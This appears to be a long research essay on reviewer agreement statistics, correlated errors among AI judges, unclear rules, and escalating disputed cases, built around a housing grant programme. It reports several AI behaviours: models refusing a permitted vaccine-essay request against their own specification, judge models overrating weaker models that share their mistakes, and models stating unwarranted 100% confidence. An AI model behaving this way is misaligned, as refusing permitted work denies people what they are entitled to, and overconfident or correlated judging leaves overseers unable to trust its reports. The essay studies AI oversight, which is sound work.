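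Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each judge 95% of cases correctly, whether the right answer is approval or refusal, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of cases, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the applications deserve refusal and 0.40 if only 4% do.

The best-known remedy is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement, Pe, differently. For yes-or-no answers, Pe is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of approvals. The rationale is that reviewers guess only on hard cases, and lopsided answers suggest that few cases were hard. For the boilers, q is 0.975, Pe is about 0.05 and AC1 is 0.95. For the fences, AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa.

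In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend using AC1 in general. They had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials. The evaluators agreed in 84% of cases on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. AC1 was 0.88. However, a programme that relied on AC1 would have missed a problem with the evaluators. AC1 was 0.78 for the trials' design, yet Zec and colleagues write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs apart.

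Rare answers also affect AC1, but in the opposite direction from kappa. For the two equally accurate reviewers above, AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89 as refusals become rare, while kappa falls. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and doesn't repair kappa. It seems better to publish the four counts and calculate agreement separately for each answer. For refusals, this is twice the number of shared refusals divided by the total number of refusals made by both reviewers. The result is 0% for boilers and 95% for fences, which readers are unlikely to misread. A programme that finds too few refusals to draw useful conclusions can sample them at a higher rate.

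### Labels such as "moderate"

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. A kappa of 0 or less is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but thought them a useful guide.

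On this scale, two changed boiler cases out of 100 would move the reviewers from "poor" to "moderate". The two equally accurate reviewers would be "almost perfect" or "fair" depending on how many applications deserve refusal. The same kappa can also occur with quite different rates of agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators who picked one of two options agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. On a yes-or-no question to which they seldom answered yes, kappa was 0.41, which implies about 88% agreement. AC1 for the same yes-or-no answers was 0.85, so switching formulas would have changed the label from "moderate" to "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 for this reason.

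Social scientists often use a stricter rule for alpha, with 0.8 as the standard for reliable data and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. But no fixed limit can suit every task. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes a proposal to compare a score with what other groups of reviewers achieve on the same task. For the grant programme, a second pair of trained caseworkers could judge the same fences. If they also reach 0.90, the first pair's result is at least repeatable.

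### From agreement to a correct decision

Independent reviewers can agree on a wrong decision, though people often argue that their agreement proves it right. That argument resembles a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He showed that if every voter is right more often than not, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Both conditions can fail when reviewers check an AI system.

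A reviewer who is right 90% of the time overall may still be bad at one kind of case. Suppose two reviewers tend to underestimate electrical faults and judge only 40% of frayed cables correctly. Even if they err independently, they will both be right on 16% of the cables and both wrong on 36%, so when they agree, they are wrong 69% of the time. Adding a third reviewer with the same weakness would make matters worse.

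Independence is harder to achieve than it sounds. Blind review stops reviewers from influencing each other, but they may still have read the same misleading guidance, or the same file. If the file wrongly records a boiler as working, everyone who relies on it will make the same error. The correlation between two reviewers' errors measures how far this happens. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same cases. If each errs in a share p of cases and the correlation is φ, then

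share of cases on which both are wrong = p² + φp(1 − p)

If two reviewers are each wrong in 10% of cases, both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent and in 4.6% when the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The correlation also makes them agree more often, in 89% of cases instead of 82%. When they agree on a yes-or-no answer, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent and 5.2% of the time if the errors are correlated. Someone who watched only the agreement rate would therefore think the checks had improved.

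When the system rarely errs, reviewers' shared objections are even less reliable. Suppose these two reviewers check 1,000 of the system's decisions, of which 40 are wrong. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they will both object to about 32 of the wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones. If their mistakes correlate at 0.4, they will both object to about 34 wrong decisions and 44 right ones, so more than half of their shared objections will be mistaken. When both pass a decision, they are right more than 99% of the time, mainly because most of the system's decisions were already right.

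Reviewers can also apply a bad rule consistently. If the criteria require a photograph with every claim, two careful reviewers will refuse a family with a collapsed ceiling and no camera. Their kappa could be 1 while the programme turns away the people it set out to help. James notes more generally that agreement shows consistency, and that simplistic or biased instructions can produce a lot of it. Caseworkers may well also agree more when they have five minutes for a file that needs twenty, since they will all fall back on the most obvious answer.

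Reviewers can agree on an answer for different reasons. One caseworker may refuse a stairlift because of its cost and another because she thinks the tenant has moved out. Reviewers can also notice the same problem but give different answers. Zyska and colleagues describe two instructors who noticed that a proposal lacked a clear research question, but one gave it 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0. Asking reviewers for a one-line reason with each answer would reveal both situations.

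### Nine judges and about two votes

Researchers can measure how strongly AI reviewers' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Two datasets tested language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the models chose between two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

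To express the overlap in errors as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Combining all nine removed about as much random error as combining two independent judges would. On the other two datasets, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes.

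Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between the judges' errors. That limit is about 2.6 for Kohli's main dataset, and five judges already provided 1.96. If the grant programme had three AI reviewers whose errors correlated at 0.4, they would provide about 1.7 effective votes, and adding similar reviewers could not raise the total above 2.5.

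All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset. Kohli calculates that there would have been less than one such item if their errors had been independent. The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so they gave the same wrong answer 29 times. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but an organisation that approved them all without further checks would have accepted a wrong answer in about one in eleven of those cases.

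The task may explain part of this. People can reasonably disagree about whether "the boiler is broken" implies "the tenant has no heating", and Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those that most divided the human labellers. Some of the models' shared "errors" were probably defensible minority readings. But contested labels can't explain all of it, because the models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On another benchmark, where they chose the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99.

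*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in results from two public leaderboards, which covered 349 and 71 models and used more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions each. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and even models with nothing in common might choose it.

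More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar errors than weak ones, even after allowing for a shared developer. A programme that replaces its reviewer with a better model should expect fewer mistakes, but the reviewer may share the remaining ones with the system it is checking. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

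They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each picking a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of that difference is appropriate, since several firms may rightly reject the same unsuitable person. But it also means that a second model's opinion helps a refused grant applicant less than an independent opinion would.

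### When a panel is still worth having

The panel in Kohli's study was little or no more accurate than its best member. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two language datasets, the best judge was more accurate, at 84.2% against the majority's 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a statistical model of their errors, made little difference.

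Defenders of panels can reply that nobody knows in advance which judge is best. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large one, and notes that a panel naturally beats the average judge. Here, the nine judges' average accuracy on the main dataset was 67.5%, and the majority improved on it by 4.5 percentage points. That is a real benefit for an organisation with no reliable set of correct answers. An organisation that has such a set may do better to find its best reviewer and spend the rest of the money on people.

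A larger panel did better in an easier setting. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked labels for 12,726 product descriptions, for example whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They used 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, its majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better.

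However, the comparison is biased in the panel's favour. For 89% of the products, the panel's majority agreed with the original, automatically generated label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without asking a person. They then counted any dissenting judge as wrong. This procedure also helps explain why unanimous answers scored 100%. Their separate audit is better evidence, because an expert checked the labels and overturned none of 100 unanimous cases, compared with 12 of 300 in which the majority agreed with the label but some judges dissented. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the unanimous answers could still be wrong. That is well below the 9% in Kohli's study, perhaps because a product description usually gives enough information to determine the right answer, while a pair of loosely related sentences often doesn't.

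Scarinci and colleagues looked for a panel of judges who often disagreed with each other but whose majority verdict matched the experts', since that suggests that the judges' mistakes cancel out. Low agreement can also mean that the judges are careless, so this works only if someone checks the majority against reliable answers.

### Making reviewers more independent

Giving the same model new instructions helps little. When Kohli reworded the task or reversed the order of the possible answers, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies helps somewhat more, but not reliably. In Scarinci and colleagues' work, three models, each with one set of instructions, reached 91.8% accuracy, against 89.9% for one model with three sets. In Kohli's study, two models from the same family made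 only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Giving reviewers different evidence should help more, because they can't correct a false statement in the file just by reading it carefully. One grant reviewer might work from the application while another calls the tenant or looks at the contractor's photographs. Using different methods can also help. A simple program that compares the claimed cost with past invoices will make many mistakes, but probably not the ones a language model makes when it reads a persuasive letter.

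People are probably the most useful addition to an AI panel, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But that study treated the majority human answer as correct, so it could not detect mistakes that most people shared. James points out that human experts with the same training can also share blind spots, and Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models tend to have trouble with the same texts. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

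The grant programme can measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap by giving them a set of cases with known answers and counting how often two reviewers are wrong on the same case. In 200 cases, two reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time would share about two errors if they erred independently and about nine if their errors correlated at 0.4. The known answers need to come from better evidence than the reviewers had, such as a visit to the property. If they come from the same files, a mistake in a file will count as the right answer, and reviewers who repeat it will appear to be correct.

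## When disagreement shows that the criteria are unclear

Suppose two caseworkers judge the 300 ordinary applications in the month's sample blind, and differ on 30 of them. Programme staff should read those 30 files, because the count alone doesn't show what to fix. A caseworker may have been careless, a file may lack an important fact, the criteria may allow two readings, or the caseworkers may disagree about what matters most. The remedy depends on the cause, so retraining a careful caseworker won't help if a clause is ambiguous, and neither will rewording the clause if the file doesn't show whether the tenant has moved out.

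### Four causes and a test for each

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unstable reviewer | Give the same reviewer the same file again | The reviewer changes the answer |
| Missing information | Find the fact and give it to both reviewers | They now agree |
| Unclear or conflicting criteria | Rewrite the rule and repeat the review | Agreement rises on the cases the rule covers |
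| Different values | Ask each side for its reasons | They accept the same facts and the same reading of the rule, but weigh them differently |

It makes sense to repeat the reviews first, because this is cheap and shows how much disagreement to expect from unsteadiness alone. Suppose caseworker A changes her answer on 12 of the 300 files and caseworker B changes his on 18. They disagree with themselves at an average rate of 5%, and with each other at a rate of 10%. If A would approve a given file with probability a and B with probability b, then over all the files

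disagreement with each other = average disagreement with themselves + average of (a − b)²

The last term is zero if both caseworkers have the same tendencies on every file. Here it is 5%, so unsteadiness accounts for about half of the 30 disagreements, and lasting differences between the two caseworkers account for the rest. The calculation assumes that the caseworkers don't remember their first answers, so the programme should wait a few weeks before repeating the reviews.

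AI reviewers can also be inconsistent. Dong (2026) studied AI models that check code written by other models in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. One AI rater judged whether a program's written specification determined what the program should do. The rater saw eleven items twice, with identical text and evidence, and gave the same yes-or-no answer both times on only seven.

A reviewer may also waver because the rule is unclear. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had an AI model assess 100 contested decisions from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion communities, 1,000 times each at four levels of randomness. At every level, the results for cases that had flipped in an earlier test varied about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as those for stable cases. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, conclude that ambiguous rules cause most of the variation.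 Their results show that some cases are persistently harder for this model, but missing facts or a weakness in the model could produce the same pattern. Carelessness is a reasonable guess when a grant reviewer's changes of mind are scattered across all kinds of repair, but if they cluster around one clause, the programme should check whether that clause is clear.

Missing information can easily be mistaken for a problem with the criteria. Dong wanted to know whether auditors miss more faults when the specification is unclear, and asked the AI rater to compare programs whose faults auditors had missed with programs whose faults they had caught. But 42 of the 53 entries for caught faults didn't show the input on which the program failed, and the rater answered "cannot tell" to all 42. The share rated unclear was 54 percentage points higher for missed faults than for caught ones. After Dong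 supplied the inputs and ran the rating again, the difference fell to 20 points. Some of the drop may come from rerunning the rating, since this rater's answers varied between runs, but the first comparison was unfair because most of the entries for caught faults lacked evidence the rater needed.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for moderating posts that combine images and text, sorts reviewers' conflicts by type before settling them. It separates conflicts over where a rule's boundary lies, whether the rule applies to a particular post, and whether the rules that apply lead to a single outcome. It treats insufficient evidence as a separate problem.

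Before rewriting any criteria, the people running the programme need to find out which one is causing the disagreement. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, ask reviewers about each criterion separately. They then count how the votes split on each criterion, using only the items where at least a set number of reviewers thought it applied. Without this restriction, a criterion that rarely applies would look clear, because reviewers agree that it is absent from most items. They also count how often criteria from different categories apply to the same item.

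They tried this on sentences from commercial documents, using nine criteria in three categories. A few criteria accounted for most of the unstable votes. Nearly half of the sentences that fit any category fit more than one, although each was supposed to receive a single label. Better definitions would not have solved this overlap. Similarly, even with a perfect definition of "urgent", the grant programme would need a rule about which criterion comes first when urgency favours one household and cost favours another.

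To test a new wording, the programme can randomly assign half of its reviewers the old rule and half the new one, and have them all judge files they haven't seen. If the same reviewers reread the same files instead, they might agree more often only because they had discussed them.

The programme can detect differences in values only if it asks reviewers why they decided as they did. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose a way to automate this. Several AI reviewers give a decision and their reasons, and software measures how similar the reasons are. If the reasons are similar but the decisions differ, the method treats the disagreement as a conflict of values and sends the case to a person. If the reasons differ as well, it treats the disagreement as a difference in how the reviewers understood the case, and looks for more context first.

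Wawer and Chudziak tested the idea on 600 comments from a hate speech dataset, using five copies of one model instructed to take different perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.78 for the supposed conflicts of value and 0.75 for the supposed differences of interpretation. That gap is too small to show the method can tell the two apart. Human disagreement also averaged 0.64 on the 24 comments where the models gave the same decision for similar reasons, which the system would normally decide automatically. Wawer and Chudziak call their results preliminary and their measure of similarity coarse. Two caseworkers writing about the cost of a stairlift may use nearly the same words and mean opposite things, so for now a person should read the reasons.

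### Revising the criteria

AI models have made it much faster to test a rule on examples. The procedure in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) is a simple loop:

1. Policy experts write a rule, choose a small number of examples and label them according to the rule.
2. The model reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the differences and ask the model to explain its labels.
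4. Where the explanations reveal an ambiguity, the experts clarify the rule.
5. The model labels the examples again, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied.

OpenAI wrote that this loop shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. But the experts may keep adjusting the policy's wording until it works only on their few examples. A grant programme that used this loop should keep back some labelled applications and test the final wording on them.

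*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write policies for training a small moderation model while using fewer labels. The team drafted a policy and had an AI model reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. An AI labelling system then applied both versions to the same content. The team read only the items on which the labels differed, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real violations with the share of real violations that are flagged, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Here, the labels from one version stood in for the real violations.

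This method is good at finding ambiguous words, because only the wording changes between the two rounds of labelling. It can't find a rule that is missing from both versions. If the grant criteria omit winter heating failures, a paraphrase will omit them too, and the labels will match. Chakrabarti and colleagues also chose subjects that suited the method. They left out criteria that depend on whether a statement is true or what its author intended, since the text alone can't settle those.

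Tai and Li's 2026 procedure leaves decisions about any new substantive criterion to whoever has authority over the concept. OpenAI's loop lacks this safeguard, so a model's suggested wording could change a policy while everyone believed they were only clarifying it.

Disagreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a rule is unclear if they are not applying the same rule. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that they rated identical content very differently, especially when it concerned certain demographic groups. Some of the seven were ready-made moderation services with built-in policies, so the disagreement among the seven matters to anyone choosing a supplier but can't show which clause of a customer's own policy needs work.

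### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

AI companies write rules for their own models, and disagreement can reveal gaps in those too. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. In further versions, the user strongly favoured one value or the other. The study produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

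Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, which strongly opposes the value, to 6, which strongly favours it. The researchers had every answer placed on both scales and calculated a disagreement score:

D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

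They counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, to test whether these disagreements pointed to unclear rules. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked answers from the five OpenAI models against the document. The researchers flagged an answer if at least two judges found that it broke the rules or could not tell whether it did.

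| 1,000 random scenarios from each group | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models were flagged for breaking the rules in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. If the rules are clear, five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one, so when all five fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. In one such scenario, providing risky information would break a safety rule, but refusing would break the instruction to assume that users have good intentions.

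The main weakness of the result is that it depends on AI judges that often disagreed. Pairs of judges agreed on about 70% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa across the judges was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while o3 flagged 35.5%. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% figure rises to 49.4%. o3 was also one of the five models being tested.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the judges' disagreements are further evidence of unclear rules, since most of them came from different readings of the document. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted a curriculum that contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy. This does look like a gap in the rule. But the flags include answers where the judges could not tell whether a rule was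 broken, so unclear rules raise the failure rate even when no model has clearly broken one. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that disputed scenarios and unclear passages tend to occur together, but weaker evidence about how often the models broke the rules. Some requests may also be so difficult that models answer them differently and badly for reasons unrelated to the document.

Models can also agree while breaking a rule. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. In Zhang and colleagues' view, this contradicted the specification, under which no topic was off limits and models should present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement would have missed this case. Only 26,295 scenarios remained in the set that sharply divided OpenAI's models, so such cases may be numerous even if they are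 a small share of the rest.

The scenarios were written to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The percentages also cover only one version of the specification. Zhang and colleagues did not retest the models with rewritten passages, so the study can't show that clearer wording would have reduced disagreement among the models.

### What happens when someone changes the rules

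Daniel Ho, who led the study of the veterans' board, also worked on a randomised trial with food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. The county's food programme inspects 11,000 establishments (Elias and Ho, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). Starting in 2014, a random half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague (Ho and Elias, *Government Under Review*, 2016). They took turns leading the inspection but scored violations separately. The pairs then discussed their differences, according to *Does Peer Review Work?*, an article on the trial.

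The inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time when looking at the same conditions. Missing information is a less likely explanation here than in a review of paper files, because both inspectors stood in the same kitchen, though one may have opened a fridge that the other ignored. Ho and Elias used the disagreements to identify the violations that caused the most confusion, and trained inspectors on those. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of inspectors with and without this programme. But the programme combined joint visits, discussion and training, so the comparison can't show what clearer written rules would achieve by themselves.

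*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attempt to change the rules. The checklist has 21 yes-or-no questions about how well researchers report studies that use statistics to sort people into groups by how they change over time. Five AI models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that human experts had already assessed. Depending on the question, the models matched the human answers anywhere from about 10% of the time to nearly always.

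The team then looked for the causes and consulted eight experts on a new version. One question was whether a study gave the number of people in each group for all the statistical models tested. The AI models often answered yes after finding the numbers for just one. The new checklist has separate questions for the final statistical model and for all of them. The team also added examples of what would count to a question on whether a study described the distribution of its data. With the new checklist, Fleiss' kappa for the five AI models and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the stress studies. It was 0.60 and 0.61 on two new sets of studies, about educational achievement and adolescent delinquency.

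Part of that increase comes from how the team made the comparison. The team dropped four troublesome questions, which would raise agreement even if the others had stayed the same. For the stress studies, it matched the old human answers to the new questions where it could, instead of having people reassess the studies with the new checklist. The two new sets of studies help, but without results for the old checklist on them, we can't tell how much the revision improved agreement.

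The question about group sizes also shows why better agreement after a revision doesn't prove that the old rule was ambiguous. "All models tested" is clear enough. The AI models didn't check all of them, so by Tai and Li's standard they made an error. Splitting the question made it easier to answer correctly, which is a good reason to split it, but this doesn't show that human caseworkers had also misunderstood the old wording.

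Dong's study tested the effect of adding a missing rule to a specification. It began with 110 faulty programs that passed the tests their AI author could see but failed hidden tests. Three families of AI auditors missed 57 of them in every reading. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the specification didn't settle which answer the hidden tests would expect. For 32 of the 44, an AI model that had seen the failing inputs, but not the expected answers, added one rule to the specification. An auditor then read each program four times with the original specification, four times with the added rule and four times with a placebo addition of the same length.

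The auditor diagnosed nine of the 32 faults with the added rule, and none with the original specification or the placebo. Among the 23 programs whose specifications a third AI rater also considered unclear, it diagnosed eight faults with the added rule and none with the original. But the nine successes came from only five programming problems, and a test that allows for this gives p = 0.06. The placebo may also have clarified some specifications by accident, which would make it an improper control. Another model rated the specifications with the added rule as clearer than those with the placebo, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no difference. AI models, including the agent that ran the study, made all the ratings and diagnoses.

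The quality of the added rules may matter more than the significance test. In 23 of the 32 cases, the new rule completely contradicted what the hidden tests required. The auditor diagnosed none of those faults but all nine of the others. Dong made this comparison after seeing the results, and the nine may have been easier. But the AI model guessed the missing rule wrongly in most cases, even though it was given the failing inputs. A grant programme could let a model draft a clause on stairlifts, but the managers would have to decide whether the clause matches what they want.

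### Disputes that better wording can't settle

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often moderation decisions are disputed, using 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities over five years. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

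Many of these disputes began with a crude automatic filter. One filter removed a comment because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms, but the writer was joking about being a poor European, and a human moderator restored the comment. The paper's figures for how often this happens are hard to reconcile. It says that 46% of disputed actions involved a bot, but also that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. On either figure, much of the disagreement is a reason to improve the filter rather than evidence that the rule against racism is unclear.

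In disputes between people, trolling made up almost 10% of the cases with a usable reason, against 5% of undisputed cases. Harassment, threats of suicide and brigading, in which users of one community disrupt another community together, were also more common among the disputed cases. Breaches of formatting rules were more common among the undisputed ones. Moderators can check a formatting rule by counting the characters in a title, but to identify trolling they have to guess whether someone who asks an irritating question means to irritate.

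A longer definition of trolling won't reveal what the writer intended. The writer's earlier comments might, so a moderator can settle some of these disputes by looking for the missing information. Alipour and colleagues found that the text alone helped a model predict the outcome less in cases that people disputed than in undisputed cases that people had handled. They infer that better models may not be enough, and suggest sending disputed cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. But they gave the models a comment and the community's rules without the surrounding conversation, so their evidence supports the claim that the text is limited better than the claim that better models may not be enough.

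Other disputes would remain even if everyone knew the facts. Two moderators may agree that a post is an angry attack on a politician and still differ over whether their community should allow it. A rule can decide such cases, but it will settle a conflict of values as well as an ambiguity. The moderators who lose the argument may apply the rule consistently and still think it wrong.

One in seven is a rough guide to other settings. The communities had chosen to publish their moderation logs, and most of these communities were political or controversial. The moderators did not review cases blind, so some may have left a colleague's decision alone out of politeness. Most importantly, a case counted as disputed only if a second moderator acted on it, so a random cross-check of the remaining six in seven would probably have found more disagreement.

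### Asking whether the rules support a decision

O'Herlihy and Català argue that organisations should judge an AI decision by whether the rules support it, rather than by whether it matches a human's decision. When the rules allow two answers, a system that picks a different one from the human has not made a mistake.

In their method, an AI auditor reads a post, the rules, past decisions and a proposed decision. It explains its reasoning and cites a rule. It then says whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and finally rates the proposed one as clearly supported, plausibly supported or unsupported. From these answers, O'Herlihy and Català calculate two figures:

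Defensibility Index = share of decisions rated clearly or plausibly supported

Ambiguity Index = share of decisions for which the rules could also support the opposite

In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, a moderation model had an F1 score of 45.7% against human decisions but a Defensibility Index of 92.3%. When the model approved posts that people had removed, the auditor found 79.8% of the approvals defensible. In about 6% of cases, the model and the human agreed on a decision that the auditor thought no rule supported.

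The gap between 45.7% and 92.3% is less dramatic than it sounds because F1 ignores posts that both the human and the model approved, while the Defensibility Index includes them. Approvals are usually easy to defend, since a moderator needs a rule to remove a post but not to leave it up. A model that approved almost everything could therefore score well on the Defensibility Index.

Their best experiment changes only the rules. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community for asking questions, under three versions of those rules.

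| Rules given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 98.1% | 7.4% |

The short descriptions accounted for most of the reduction in ambiguity. For removals, they reduced the Ambiguity Index from 32.0% to 10.2%, and the full text reduced it no further. A programme with limited time might therefore do well to add a sentence or two to every rule before writing a long manual for any of them. However, the experiment measured how ambiguous the rules were for one AI model. It did not test whether human moderators who read the longer version would agree more often.

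The Ambiguity Index also includes plain mistakes. If a decision is wrong under a clear rule, the rule supports the opposite decision, and the auditor counts the case as ambiguous. The auditor did this for 86% to 90% of the decisions it rated as unsupported. In the random sample, these cases could account for roughly a third of the index, so a programme that uses the index to find unclear rules should remove them first.

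O'Herlihy and Català recognise the objection that their method may measure only the auditor's preferences. They answer partly that an auditor biased towards the moderation model would have rated its decisions as less defensible. That seems backwards, since such an auditor would give the high ratings they found. Better evidence is that the auditor's ratings changed with the rules and correlated at 0.66 with those of 121 people, though those people judged only 30 cases. Reddit had not deployed the method when the paper appeared.

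They also defend some ambiguity as deliberate. Very specific rules create loopholes, and a general principle lets moderators deal with situations that nobody foresaw. This is a fair point, and it applies to the grant programme too. If "essential repairs" became a list of 40 items, a caseworker would have to refuse a dangerous repair that wasn't on it.

Their approach usefully corrects agreement rates, because it keeps a programme from counting every reasonable difference as an error, but it would be a poor replacement for them. When the system funded four cheap repairs and put off the roof beam, the criteria supported every decision, so the Defensibility Index would have been 100%. Suppose also that two tenants with the same broken stairlift apply in the same week, and the system approves one application and refuses the other. If the rules could support either answer, the auditor would pass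 both decisions, even though the tenant who was refused would have good reason to complain.

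## Sending disputed and uncertain cases to a further reviewer

Some applications will be hard to decide however well the programme writes its criteria, and these are worth extra time. The programme needs a rule for identifying them and a way to reach a final decision on each.

### Three triggers and their costs

One reason to send a case to a further reviewer is that two reviewers disagree about it. This requires a second review of every case, which is practical only if an AI model does it. The grant programme's AI reviewer objects to 6% of the 9,800 ordinary decisions, so caseworkers would receive 588 disputed cases a month. At twenty minutes each, that is 196 hours of work. Adding more reviewers produces more disputes. Wawer and Chudziak report in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* that, in a similar test of their five-perspective method, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict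 on 446 of 600 comments. Sending three-quarters of cases to a further reviewer would save little work, though ordinary cases should cause fewer disputes, because people strongly disagreed about a third of the comments in the test.

Another reason to escalate a case is that the model gives different answers when it reads the same file several times. Checking for this requires a few extra runs but no second model. It won't catch consistent errors, such as a model misreading the same clause in every run.

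The easiest trigger for further review is low confidence, which the system can report along with its decision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had suffered after a scan. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, which gives little basis for choosing which of those cases to review. Other systems' confidence was more useful, though far from reliable. In one half of the cases, Claude Opus 5 was right 75.7% of the time overall and 83.1% of the time on the cases it was most confident about.

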